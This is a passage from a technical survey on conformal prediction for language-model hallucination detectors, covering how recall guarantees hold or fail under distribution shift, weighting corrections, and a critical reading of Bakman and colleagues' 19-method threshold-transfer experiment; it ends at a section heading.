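Conformal prediction gives an operator a threshold whose error rate has a proven upper limit, for any model and any score distribution. The main condition is exchangeability, meaning that calibration and deployment examples could swap places without changing their joint distribution. Distribution shift usually violates this condition. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s, and Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the guarantee remains without exchangeability.

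### Split conformal calibration for a detector

The simplest version, split conformal calibration, uses labelled answers that played no part in training the model or the detector. Say the detector should miss at most a share *a* of wrong answers. The operator then takes four steps:

1. Collect *n* wrong answers from the calibration set and compute their uncertainty scores.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
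3. Compute *k* = ⌊*a*(*n* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest score and flag every new answer that scores above it.

With *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.1, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the 99 wrong answers. When a new wrong answer is ranked with them, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The detector misses it only if it lands in the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time.

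This is almost the threshold an operator would choose anyway to get 90% recall on the calibration set. The formula mainly matters when there are few wrong answers. If *a*(*n* + 1) is below 1, *k* is 0 and the only safe choice is to flag everything. A 10% miss rate therefore needs at least 9 wrong answers, and a 1% miss rate needs at least 99. If a model errs on 5% of questions, finding 99 wrong answers means labelling about 2,000 of its answers.

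The proof takes one line. Write *U*<sub>1</sub>, …, *U<sub>n</sub>* for the calibration scores, *U*<sub>(k)</sub> for the *k*-th smallest of them and *U*<sub>n+1</sub> for the score of the new wrong answer, and assume no ties:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(U_{n+1} \le U_{(k)}) = P(\text{rank of } U_{n+1} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le a$$

The third equality uses exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the *n* + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take each rank. If wrong answers in deployment tend to score lower than those in the calibration set, low ranks become more likely and the equality no longer holds.

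The proof doesn't require a good score, so the method controls recall but not the FPR, which depends on the score's quality. Random scores, for example, would satisfy the guarantee by flagging about 90% of wrong answers, but they would also flag about 90% of correct ones.

Only the wrong answers have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee survives a change in the base rate alone.

The proof doesn't cover a new wrong answer whose score equals the threshold. In the first section's invented example, 15 of the 150 wrong answers scored 0. With *a* = 0.1, *k* is 15, so the threshold is 0. Flagging scores equal to the threshold would restore the guarantee, but here it would flag every answer. The operator could instead break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. The detector would then flag a new answer that scored 0, right or wrong, with probability 1/16.

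### An average over cases

The 90% is an average in two respects, and both can surprise an operator.

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so any single threshold is still subject to the sampling error described in the previous section. If many operators each calibrated on their own sample of 99 wrong answers, the true recall of their thresholds would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (for scores without ties), and about 6% of the thresholds would have a true recall below 85%.

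The guarantee also averages over the questions that users ask. If half of the wrong answers concern medicine and half concern law, a detector that misses 2% of the medical errors and 18% of the legal ones misses 10% overall. That meets the guarantee, but a lawyer who relies on the detector gets a recall of 82%. The operator can make the guarantee hold for each topic by calibrating each one separately, but this requires a calibration set of wrong answers for every topic. If a set contains only ten wrong answers, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and the true recall varies between such sets with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

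### Conformal factuality and abstention

A biography of a politician may contain nine true claims and one false one, so flagging the whole text would also flag the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead split a long answer into claims, score each one, drop those with low scores and merge the rest into a shorter answer. The scores here measure confidence, so a high score means that a claim is probably true.

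Suppose an answer makes four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The filter must drop everything up to 0.6 to make the answer fully correct, including the true claim at 0.4. The safe threshold for this answer is therefore 0.6. Mohri and Hashimoto compute the safe threshold *r<sub>i</sub>* for each of *n* calibration questions and take

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } r_1,\dots,r_n$$

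where α is the share of answers that may contain an error. For 50 questions and α = 0.2, this is the 41st smallest. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer's safe threshold lies at or below this value with probability at least 1 − α, and then every claim that remains is correct. An empty answer counts as correct, so a strict enough filter can always reach the target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, FActScore (biographies), MATH (competition problems) and Natural Questions. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. The score that worked best counted how many of five additional sampled answers contained the claim.

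On the biographies, the filter kept around half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On Natural Questions, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 points. On MATH, it removed a tenth of the claims and raised the share by a similar amount. Averaged over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, factuality followed the target closely. It varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test half had only 25 questions.

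Conformal abstention is the special case of an answer with one claim, where removing the claim means declining to answer. With α = 0.1, a service that abstains shows a wrong answer to at most 10% of *all questions*, including the ones it declines, whereas the detector misses at most 10% of *wrong answers*. If the service declines 60% of questions, up to a quarter of the answers that users see could be wrong.

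The base rate also affects the two guarantees differently. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, a service can meet the 10% limit while letting through a third of the errors. If harder questions then raise the base rate to 60% and the scores of wrong answers stay as they were, the service still lets through a third of the errors, but 20% of all users get a wrong answer. A threshold calibrated for recall would have kept its guarantee, because the share of errors it catches would not have changed.

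### How much recall can a shift cost?

In conformal prediction, *coverage* is the probability that the guaranteed event occurs. For the detector, coverage is recall. How far recall can fall when the data shift depends on the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions for wrong answers. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

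Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short argument. "A wrong answer scores above the threshold" is one such event, so for any fixed threshold its probability can change by no more than the distance. Averaging over calibration sets doesn't alter that:

$$|\text{recall}_{\text{old}} - \text{recall}_{\text{new}}| \le d_{TV}(\text{old scores},\ \text{new scores})$$

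The bell-curve detector from the previous section had 90% recall, which fell to 61% when all its scores fell by 1. The distance between the original and shifted bell curves is 0.38, so the bound allows recall to drop as low as 52%. Raising the scores by 1 gives the same distance, but recall rises to 99%. Barber and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

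Their own bound also covers data that drift gradually or depend on one another, and it lets the operator give each calibration example a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{lost coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

*Z* is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, *Z<sup>i</sup>* is the same sequence with the new example and example *i* swapped, and *R* replaces each example with its score. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the bound is zero. Otherwise, examples that differ from the new one and have large weights reduce coverage the most.

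To use the weights in a detector, the operator gives calibration answer *i* a share *w<sub>i</sub>*/(1 + Σ*w*) and the new answer a share 1/(1 + Σ*w*). The threshold is the highest calibration score for which the shares of the calibration answers scoring below it, plus the new answer's share, add up to at most *a*. If every weight is 1, the threshold is again the *k*-th smallest score.

An operator who expects gradual drift could multiply a calibration answer's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the standard method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a weighted version stayed close to it. But if the weights shrink too fast, the calibration set counts for too little. With a factor of 0.9 per answer, the old answers' weights total less than 9, however many there are. The new answer, which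 has a weight of 1, then makes up more than 10% of the total weight, so a detector with a 10% miss target has to flag everything.

The weights must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data, so the operator needs a rough idea of which examples resemble future ones. The bound has limited practical use because computing it requires the score distribution of new wrong answers. To get that distribution, the operator would have to label new answers, and it would be simpler to use those labels to set a new threshold.

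### Weighting by density ratio

Tibshirani and co-authors proposed a more precise correction in 2019 for covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the distribution of outcomes for each question does not. They weight each calibration example by the density ratio, which is how much more common that kind of question is in deployment than in the calibration set:

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{density of question } x \text{ in deployment}}{\text{density of question } x \text{ in calibration}}$$

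A detector that misses 2% of medical errors and 18% of legal ones has an overall miss rate of 10% when the errors are split evenly between the two fields. If the legal share grows to 80%, the miss rate rises to 14.8%. Weighting the legal errors in the calibration set by 1.6 and the medical ones by 0.4 reproduces the new mix. The conformal method then lowers the threshold until the weighted miss rate is at most 10%.

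The guarantee is exact if the operator knows the ratio. In practice the operator has to estimate it, and Barber and colleagues note that the guarantee then depends on a good estimate. An advantage of fixed weights is that they don't reduce coverage if the data have not shifted.

Density ratios depend only on the questions, so they can't correct for a change in how the model answers them. If an operator replaces the model or changes its temperature or quantisation while users keep asking the same questions, every ratio is 1 and the threshold stays the same, even though the scores may have changed. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, point out a similar limit for image classifiers, where reweighting the old scores is generally not enough if the appearance of each class changes.

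Their experiments also show how large the loss can be. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, then altered the images' appearance and added noise. For each image, the classifier returns a set of possible digits that should include the right one 80% of the time.

| Noise level | Coverage with the old threshold | Coverage after recalibration on labelled noisy images | Average digits per set after recalibration |
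|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72% | 80% | 0.8 |
| 1.6 | 37% | 80% | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 24% | 80% | 5.5 |

Recalibrating on new labels restored coverage at every noise level, but at the highest level the prediction set contained more than half of the ten digits, because recalibration can't recover information that the score has lost.

### Conformal factuality with another model's claims

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for language models. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Chen and colleagues assumed perfect retrieval, so the model always had a text with the information it needed.

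They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions from FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions, and filtered its answers with two thresholds. They set one threshold using the hand-labelled GPT-4 claims from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, and the other using claims that Qwen3-4B had made on 50 held-out questions from the same dataset. If the guarantee carried over between models, both thresholds would reach the target.

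With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on MATH. Chen and colleagues present these results as curves without exact values, so the size of the drop is less clear than its direction. Some entailment-based scores, which measure whether the reference text supports a claim, kept factuality at the target with Qwen3-4B, but did so by removing many more correct claims. This apparent robustness disappeared when small Llama and SmolLM2 models replaced Qwen3-4B.

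The two calibration sets differed in more than the model. GPT-4 answered without reference texts, while Qwen3-4B had them. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the new ones. In a check on 200 claims, gpt-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from different labelling standards. The lesson for an operator who wants to reuse published calibration data is much the same, because the model, the use of reference texts and the labelling method tend to change together.

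In a second test, Chen and colleagues kept the calibration data but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. They used only falsehoods that a model rated as ones it might have produced. Factuality fell sharply as the share of falsehoods rose, and on MATH it fell quickly even at 10%. A single undetected falsehood makes the whole answer count as wrong, so long answers are particularly vulnerable. The test is deliberately harsh, because ordinary errors don't have to pass a plausibility check.

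Adding the same share of falsehoods to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but the filter became so strict that it left many answers empty. If the operator underestimated the share, factuality stayed below the target.

Even without a shift, every score that Chen and colleagues tested kept few of the correct claims at high targets. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain any claims after filtering, how factual those answers are, and whether they still answer the question. Within the Qwen3 family, larger scoring models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. On the biographies, a small entailment model scored the claims as well as or better than language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

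### Estimating the weights from prompts

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt density-ratio weighting to text. The ratio is hard to estimate for raw prompts, because almost every prompt is unique. Their method, DS-CP, first uses an embedding model to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. If the classifier gives a calibration prompt a probability *p* of being new, its weight is

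$$\hat w = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{number of calibration prompts}}{\text{number of new prompts}}$$

With equal numbers of old and new prompts, a prompt that looks 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets 0.25. The new prompts need no labels, but the operator must have a batch of them before setting the threshold.

The original scheme also gives each new prompt its own density ratio. For a prompt unlike anything in the calibration set, this ratio can be so large that the method returns every possible answer. DS-CP replaces it with the largest calibration weight, so a single threshold applies to the whole batch.

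Weighted conformal prediction includes more answers when few calibration prompts are relevant. If the weighted set is equivalent to only 25 equally weighted examples, between 4% and 17% of the total weight goes to the unseen answer. Once that share passes 10%, a method with a 90% target has to include every option.

Lin and colleagues used six-option multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU exam. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, mostly of the Llama-2 generation. The goal was to produce sets of options that include the correct answer 90% of the time. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell below 90% on more than half of the pairs.

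DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and left fewer pairs far below the target. It helped most where the standard method had done worst and changed little where that method already worked. This is good evidence that the weights respond to the shift, since a method that enlarged every set would have raised coverage everywhere. The sets grew, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. They compared DS-CP mainly with the standard method, so the results don't show whether it beats other corrections for shift. Their coverage guarantee is still reduced by a term for differences in the scores that the weights fail to remove.

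### From multiple choice to free text

A multiple-choice system can nearly always raise coverage by adding options to the set, and a set of all six is certain to include the right one. Free text has no complete list of answers to return, so a more cautious service can only flag more answers, decline more questions or delete more claims. The modest growth in set size on MMLU is therefore little evidence of how much usable text would remain after the same correction.

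The exam also comes with an answer key, while free-text calibration depends on judges who may disagree about one claim in four. On the exam, the model gives every option a probability, including the correct one, whereas an uncertainty score for free text usually applies only to what the model wrote. Correia and Louizos's method for estimating lost coverage without labels is similarly hard to apply to free text, because it needs the score of every possible label. They tested it on image classification and a toy regression problem.

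The weighting step could also work for a hallucination detector. If the model's behaviour on each question stays the same, the ratios that correct the mix of all questions also correct the mix of questions it gets wrong, up to a constant that cancels out. An operator could therefore weight the wrong answers in an old calibration set using only new, unlabelled prompts. Lin and colleagues did not test such a detector, and they expect open-ended text to require new scores and ways of evaluating them. An operator also could not tell from prompts alone whether the model had begun to write longer answers or make a different kind of mistake.

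## An experiment on 19 methods: does the threshold hold on new data?

In a paper presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, Bakman and colleagues directly tested how well thresholds work on new data. They chose thresholds for 19 UE methods on one dataset, applied them unchanged to answers from another, and measured how far recall was from its target. The paper also covers altered prompts, long answers and ensembles of scores.

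### Thresholds from one dataset, answers from another

Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, answered questions from three datasets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain factual questions, while GSM8K contains school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer right or wrong, including its own, by comparing it with the reference. The researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer.

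Each run used 500 answers for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Bakman and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds. Only 16 of the 19 methods work with GPT-4o-mini, because its activations and attention maps are not available.

To avoid favouring one recall target, they tried 1,001 of them, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For each target *r\** they found a threshold that met it on the calibration set, and then recorded the recall *r* that the same threshold achieved on the test set. The average recall error (ARE) is the mean gap:

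$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of targets. If there were only three targets, 80%, 90% and 95%, and the thresholds achieved 70%, 85% and 93%, the gaps would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 and the ARE would be 0.057.

The tables below give the ARE for some of the methods. Arrows point from calibration data to test data, and NQ stands for Natural Questions.

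**Llama-3-8B**

| Method | Trivia → trivia | NQ → trivia | Maths → trivia | Maths → maths | Trivia → maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.102 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.088 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Eccentricity-C | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.085 |
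| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.022 | 0.171 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.022 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 | 0.020 | 0.288 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | 0.022 | 0.275 |
| Self-Detection | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.216 |

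**GPT-4o-mini**

| Method | Trivia → trivia | NQ → trivia | Maths → trivia | Maths → maths | Trivia → maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| MARS | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Eccentricity | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Eccentricity-C | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
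| Degree matrix | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| LARS | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| P(True) | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.179 |
| Self-Detection | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 | 0.077 | 0.142 |

MARS is the length-normalised log-probability with more weight on the tokens that answer the question. INSIDE measures how much the model's activations differ between five sampled answers. Self-Detection has the model answer five paraphrases of the question and computes the entropy of the resulting answer clusters. Eccentricity-C is the answer-specific form of eccentricity.

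Moving a threshold between tasks raises the ARE far more than moving it between two sets of factual questions. With Llama, 15 of the 19 methods have an ARE above 0.10 on trivia when the threshold comes from maths, compared with four when it comes from Natural Questions. P(True), the attention score and INSIDE have a very low ARE on Llama when calibration and test data match, but reach 0.25 to 0.30 when the task changes. The highest ARE is 0.395, for LARS on GPT-4o-mini's maths answers with a trivia threshold.

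Bakman and colleagues conclude that only MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity have a consistently low error, and that every other method exceeds 0.10 at least once. But Eccentricity-C peaks at 0.098, so their figures don't quite support this unless "eccentricity" is meant to cover both versions. The 0.10 cutoff also excludes some methods by a very small margin. The plain length-normalised log-probability, which needs no extra samples, exceeds it by only 0.003.

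### What an ARE of 0.10 means for recall

Bakman and colleagues don't convert ARE into the recall an operator would get, so the conversions below are calculated from the definition of ARE.

If we plot achieved recall against target recall, a threshold that transfers perfectly gives the diagonal. The ARE is the area between the actual curve and that diagonal. Its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when every new wrong answer scores above all the old ones, so that recall is 100% whatever the target, or below all of them, so that recall is 0%.

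When the scores of wrong answers shift in one direction, the area has a simple form:

$$\text{ARE} = \left|P(U_{\text{new}} > U_{\text{old}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where *U*<sub>old</sub> and *U*<sub>new</sub> are the scores of a random wrong answer from the calibration data and one from the test data. This is an AUROC minus one half, except that it compares old errors with new errors instead of wrong answers with correct ones. For bell curves of equal width that lie *d* standard deviations apart, it equals Φ(*d*/√2) − ½.

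| ARE | Shift in standard deviations | Recall at a 90% target if scores fall | Recall at a 90% target if scores rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 87% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 82% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | 61% | 99% |
| 0.395 | 1.77 | 31% | over 99% |

The third row is the shift from the earlier bell-curve example, in which the detector began to miss four in ten errors. P(True) and the attention score on Llama are in that range. But ARE has no sign, so an operator can't tell from the tables whether a transferred threshold would miss errors or raise false alarms.

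Two shifts with the same ARE can also produce quite different recall at a given target. If the mean score of wrong answers stays the same but the standard deviation of their scores doubles, the ARE is again about 0.10, but recall at the 90% target drops to 74%, lower than in either case in the table. ARE averages over all targets, including a recall of 20% that no operator would ask for. The paper does not report the gap at 90% or 95%.

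Swapping the calibration and test data reflects the curve in the diagonal and leaves the area unchanged. A maths threshold tested on trivia should therefore give the same ARE as a trivia threshold tested on maths, apart from sampling noise and ties. For Llama, the two values are close, at 0.255 and 0.260 for P(True) and 0.169 and 0.160 for the degree matrix. Bakman and colleagues note that their maths tests agree closely with their trivia tests, but most of that agreement follows from how the metric is defined, so it shouldn't count as a second demonstration that thresholds are fragile.

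LARS on GPT-4o-mini is an exception, with 0.289 and 0.395. That difference is larger than sampling noise would normally produce, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### How much of the error is sampling noise?

Even if nothing shifts, the ARE is above zero, because two samples of wrong answers never match exactly. The size of this noise floor follows from the standard error in the section on AUROC. At a target *r*, the gap between target and achieved recall has a standard error of

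$$\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\right)}$$

where both *n*'s count only wrong answers. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average of √(*r*(1 − *r*)) over all targets is π/8, or 0.39. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{ARE from noise alone} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}}$$

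Averaging over five seeds makes the estimate steadier but doesn't lower the floor, because absolute gaps can't cancel out. With 500 calibration answers and 1,000 test answers, the floor depends on the base rate.

| Base rate | Wrong answers in calibration and test sets | ARE from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 and 50 | 0.077 |
| 10% | 50 and 100 | 0.054 |
| 30% | 150 and 300 | 0.031 |
| 70% | 350 and 700 | 0.021 |

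The paper gives no error rates, so readers can only check whether the results look plausible. When calibration and test data both come from TriviaQA, most of Llama's values lie between 0.027 and 0.047, about what noise would produce at a base rate near 30%. GPT-4o-mini's values are mostly between 0.05 and 0.08, which suggests that roughly 10% or fewer of its trivia answers were wrong.

The maths results are odder. Both models have in-domain values around 0.02, which noise alone would produce only if about 70% of the answers were wrong. That seems high for school maths, though it could happen if the models had to answer without writing out their steps. The calibration and test sets may also have shared questions. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library from the same lab, puts the GSM8K test split at about 1,320 questions, and the threshold experiment needed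 1,500 answers per run. If all of them came from that split, the two sets had at least 180 questions in common. That would lower the noise floor, so an error rate of about 55% would be enough to explain the results.

Noise also explains why a threshold from another dataset can work as well as one from the dataset being tested, or better. When GPT-4o-mini answers trivia, seven of the 16 methods do no worse with a threshold from maths than with one from trivia, and ten do better with one from Natural Questions. A harder dataset yields more wrong answers out of 500, so it gives a more precise threshold, and this can outweigh a small shift. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that the older gpt-3.5-turbo had error rates of 13% on TriviaQA and 37% on Natural Questions. At those rates, the floor would fall from 0.048 to 0.036.

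An operator whose model rarely errs might therefore get a better threshold from somewhat harder questions than from a few dozen errors on typical ones, as long as wrong answers get similar scores on both. This condition matters because P(True) and LARS both got worse when Bakman and colleagues moved from trivia to Natural Questions.

The in-domain results are poor evidence for any method. Random samples from one dataset are exchangeable, so by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, any score without ties will meet its recall targets on average. A low in-domain ARE mostly reflects the number of wrong answers. Bakman and colleagues write that most methods stay below 0.05 in this setting, except verbalised confidence and Self-Detection. This is true for Llama on trivia, where 17 of the 19 methods stay below 0.05. For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, only LARS does, and P(True) has the highest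 ARE, at 0.123.

### Why some thresholds move and others don't

**Coarse scores.** Verbalised confidence misses its recall targets even without distribution shift, probably because of ties. If a model gives "90" as its confidence for most of its wrong answers, no threshold can hit most of the targets. The paper defines the threshold as any value that hits the target exactly, but doesn't specify what happens when no such value exists. If the software takes the nearest achievable recall, a score that is identical for every wrong answer has an ARE of 0.25, close to Llama's 0.231 on maths. If it instead accepts only thresholds that reach the target, 0.231 means that about two thirds of the wrong answers shared a single score.

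Self-Detection has the same problem in a milder form, since it can take only seven values, like discrete semantic entropy on five samples.

Ties do less harm to AUROC. In *TruthTorchLM*, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.836 for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, second only to LARS. That figure alone gives no reason to expect trouble with thresholds.

**Text length.** The attention score's ARE was 0.027 with thresholds from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but 0.261 with a threshold from maths. This is probably because Bakman and colleagues' version adds up the negative logarithms along the attention diagonal without dividing by the number of tokens. No entry of an attention matrix exceeds 1, so no token can lower the sum, and longer texts tend to score higher whether or not the answer is right. Maths problems run to several sentences, while trivia questions are usually one sentence long. If length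 is the cause, dividing by the number of tokens would remove part of the shift, but the paper doesn't test this.

**Trained scores.** LARS is the most instructive failure because its training data covered both tasks. For the threshold experiment, it was trained on 8,000 answers from TriviaQA, 5,000 from Natural Questions and 5,000 from GSM8K. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) created LARS by training RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to predict whether an answer is correct. They found that leaving maths out of the training data cut its AUROC on Llama's maths answers from 0.836 to 0.684.

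LARS also ranked the answers well. The 2025 library paper reports LARS AUROCs for GPT-4o-mini of 0.852 on trivia and 0.840 on maths. Its LARS results match the best single-method PRRs in the threshold paper to two decimals, so the two papers probably share their data. A LARS threshold can therefore fail badly when moved between two tasks, even if LARS separates right from wrong answers about equally well on both.

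Different base rates of error may explain this. Suppose a model gets 10% of trivia questions and 70% of maths problems wrong. A scorer that has learned to predict errors should rate almost any maths answer as riskier than a trivia answer, so maths errors get higher scores than trivia errors. A threshold that catches 90% of trivia errors would then flag nearly all the maths answers, and one that catches 90% of maths errors would miss many trivia errors. The score would still predict errors well, but a recall target would be a poor way to set the threshold. An operator could instead flag every answer with more than a 10% risk of error on both tasks, as long as the probabilities were accurate.

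Nobody has tested this explanation on the experiment's data, and there is a competing one. Yaldiz and colleagues found that LARS works best when it is trained on answers from the same model whose answers it scores, and the threshold paper doesn't state which model produced the 18,000 training answers. If they came from Llama, the scores for GPT-4o-mini may be less reliable.

Bakman and colleagues observe that scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples generally transfer better than those based on internal states or self-assessment. Scores within each group still vary a lot. Eccentricity and the degree matrix start from the same table of similarities between the same five answers, yet when a maths threshold is applied to Llama's trivia answers, eccentricity has an ARE of 0.069 and the degree matrix has an ARE of 0.169. An operator would have to test the exact formula,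 because its family doesn't reveal much about how well it will transfer.

### What ARE leaves out

Recall depends only on wrong answers, so correct answers don't affect ARE. The bell-curve detector described earlier has 90% recall and an FPR of 24%. If the scores of correct answers rise by one standard deviation and those of wrong answers stay the same, recall is still 90% and the ARE is zero, but the FPR climbs to 61%. The operator's reviewers would be overwhelmed by false alarms, and the two results tables would not show the increase.

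Random scores would do very well in this experiment and would also satisfy the conformal guarantee. Their distribution is the same for every dataset, so their ARE would never rise above the noise floor.

The attention score comes close to this in the in-domain tests. Its AREs of 0.027 on trivia and 0.020 on maths are among the lowest for Llama, but *TruthTorchLM* reports AUROCs of 0.523 and 0.503 for the score, barely better than chance.

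The methods with stable thresholds do better than that, but high recall would still mean flagging many correct answers. For Llama, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.799 on trivia and 0.699 on maths. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept 90% recall on both would flag about 54% of correct answers on trivia and 71% on maths. The true false positive rates could differ, since real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the paper doesn't report them, or precision.

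Bakman and colleagues advise operators to calibrate on data that resemble the inputs the system will receive, and researchers to test new methods under shift. The results support both recommendations, but they support a ranking of the methods much less well, because a low ARE can come from a stable and useful score or from one that carries hardly any information. A table of recall and FPR at a single fixed threshold, such as the one set for 90% recall, would have distinguished these cases.

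### Do the results hold for newer models?

Both models date from 2024, and Bakman and colleagues list testing only two as a limitation. With a threshold set on maths questions and applied to trivia answers, 15 of 19 methods exceed an ARE of 0.10 for Llama, but only seven of 16 do for GPT-4o-mini. The claim that most UE methods are highly sensitive to shift therefore rests mainly on Llama, the smaller model, and on a change of task that few operators would make without recalibrating.

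The closest newer studies measure something else. *HalluScan*, from May 2026, chose thresholds that maximise F1 in one domain and applied them in others, averaging over six detection methods. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains, but 0.06 on commonsense questions. *HalluScan* attributes this to the difference in base rates. In its scientific domain, 93% of the answers were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% in the commonsense domain.

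F1 makes it hard to tell whether the thresholds themselves failed. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.96 at a base rate of 93% and 0.05 at 2.5%, so most of the difference in F1 between domains would appear even with a useless score. The commonsense domain also had only five hallucinations among 200 answers, so each one changes recall by 20 percentage points. *HalluScan* shows that an F1-optimal threshold transfers poorly between domains with different base rates, but not whether a recall target would still have been met.

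*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) studies more recent models, which work through a problem before they answer. It tests probability calibration rather than thresholds. The study fitted several methods on some languages, maths datasets or question-answering datasets and tested them on others. One variant, BASC-TP, had a low calibration error on familiar data, but when the maths dataset changed, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve. The study suggests this happened because the link between token probability and agreement among answers changes from one dataset to the next. Such a change would also move a threshold, and here it occurred within a single subject. Under all three types of shift, another variant, BASC-L, had the lowest average error of the methods that need only one answer per question, so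 the choice of method still matters for reasoning models.

Repeating the ARE experiment on a current model would take more labels than the original did. If a model gets only 3% of trivia questions wrong, 500 calibration answers contain about 15 errors and 1,000 test answers about 30. Noise alone would then give an ARE of about 0.10, the level that Bakman and colleagues use to separate stable methods from unstable ones. To reduce the ARE from noise to 0.03, researchers would need about 5,500 calibration answers and 11,000 test answers, or a harder dataset on which the model makes more errors.

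## Cross-dataset tests: when the ranking of answers fails too

A threshold chosen on one dataset can miss its recall target on another for two reasons. The scores may have shifted while still ranking most wrong answers above most correct ones, or they may no longer separate the two groups. A new threshold fixes only the first problem. We can't tell which problem occurred from the average recall errors in the previous section, because those depend only on the scores of wrong answers.

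### Threshold failure and ranking failure

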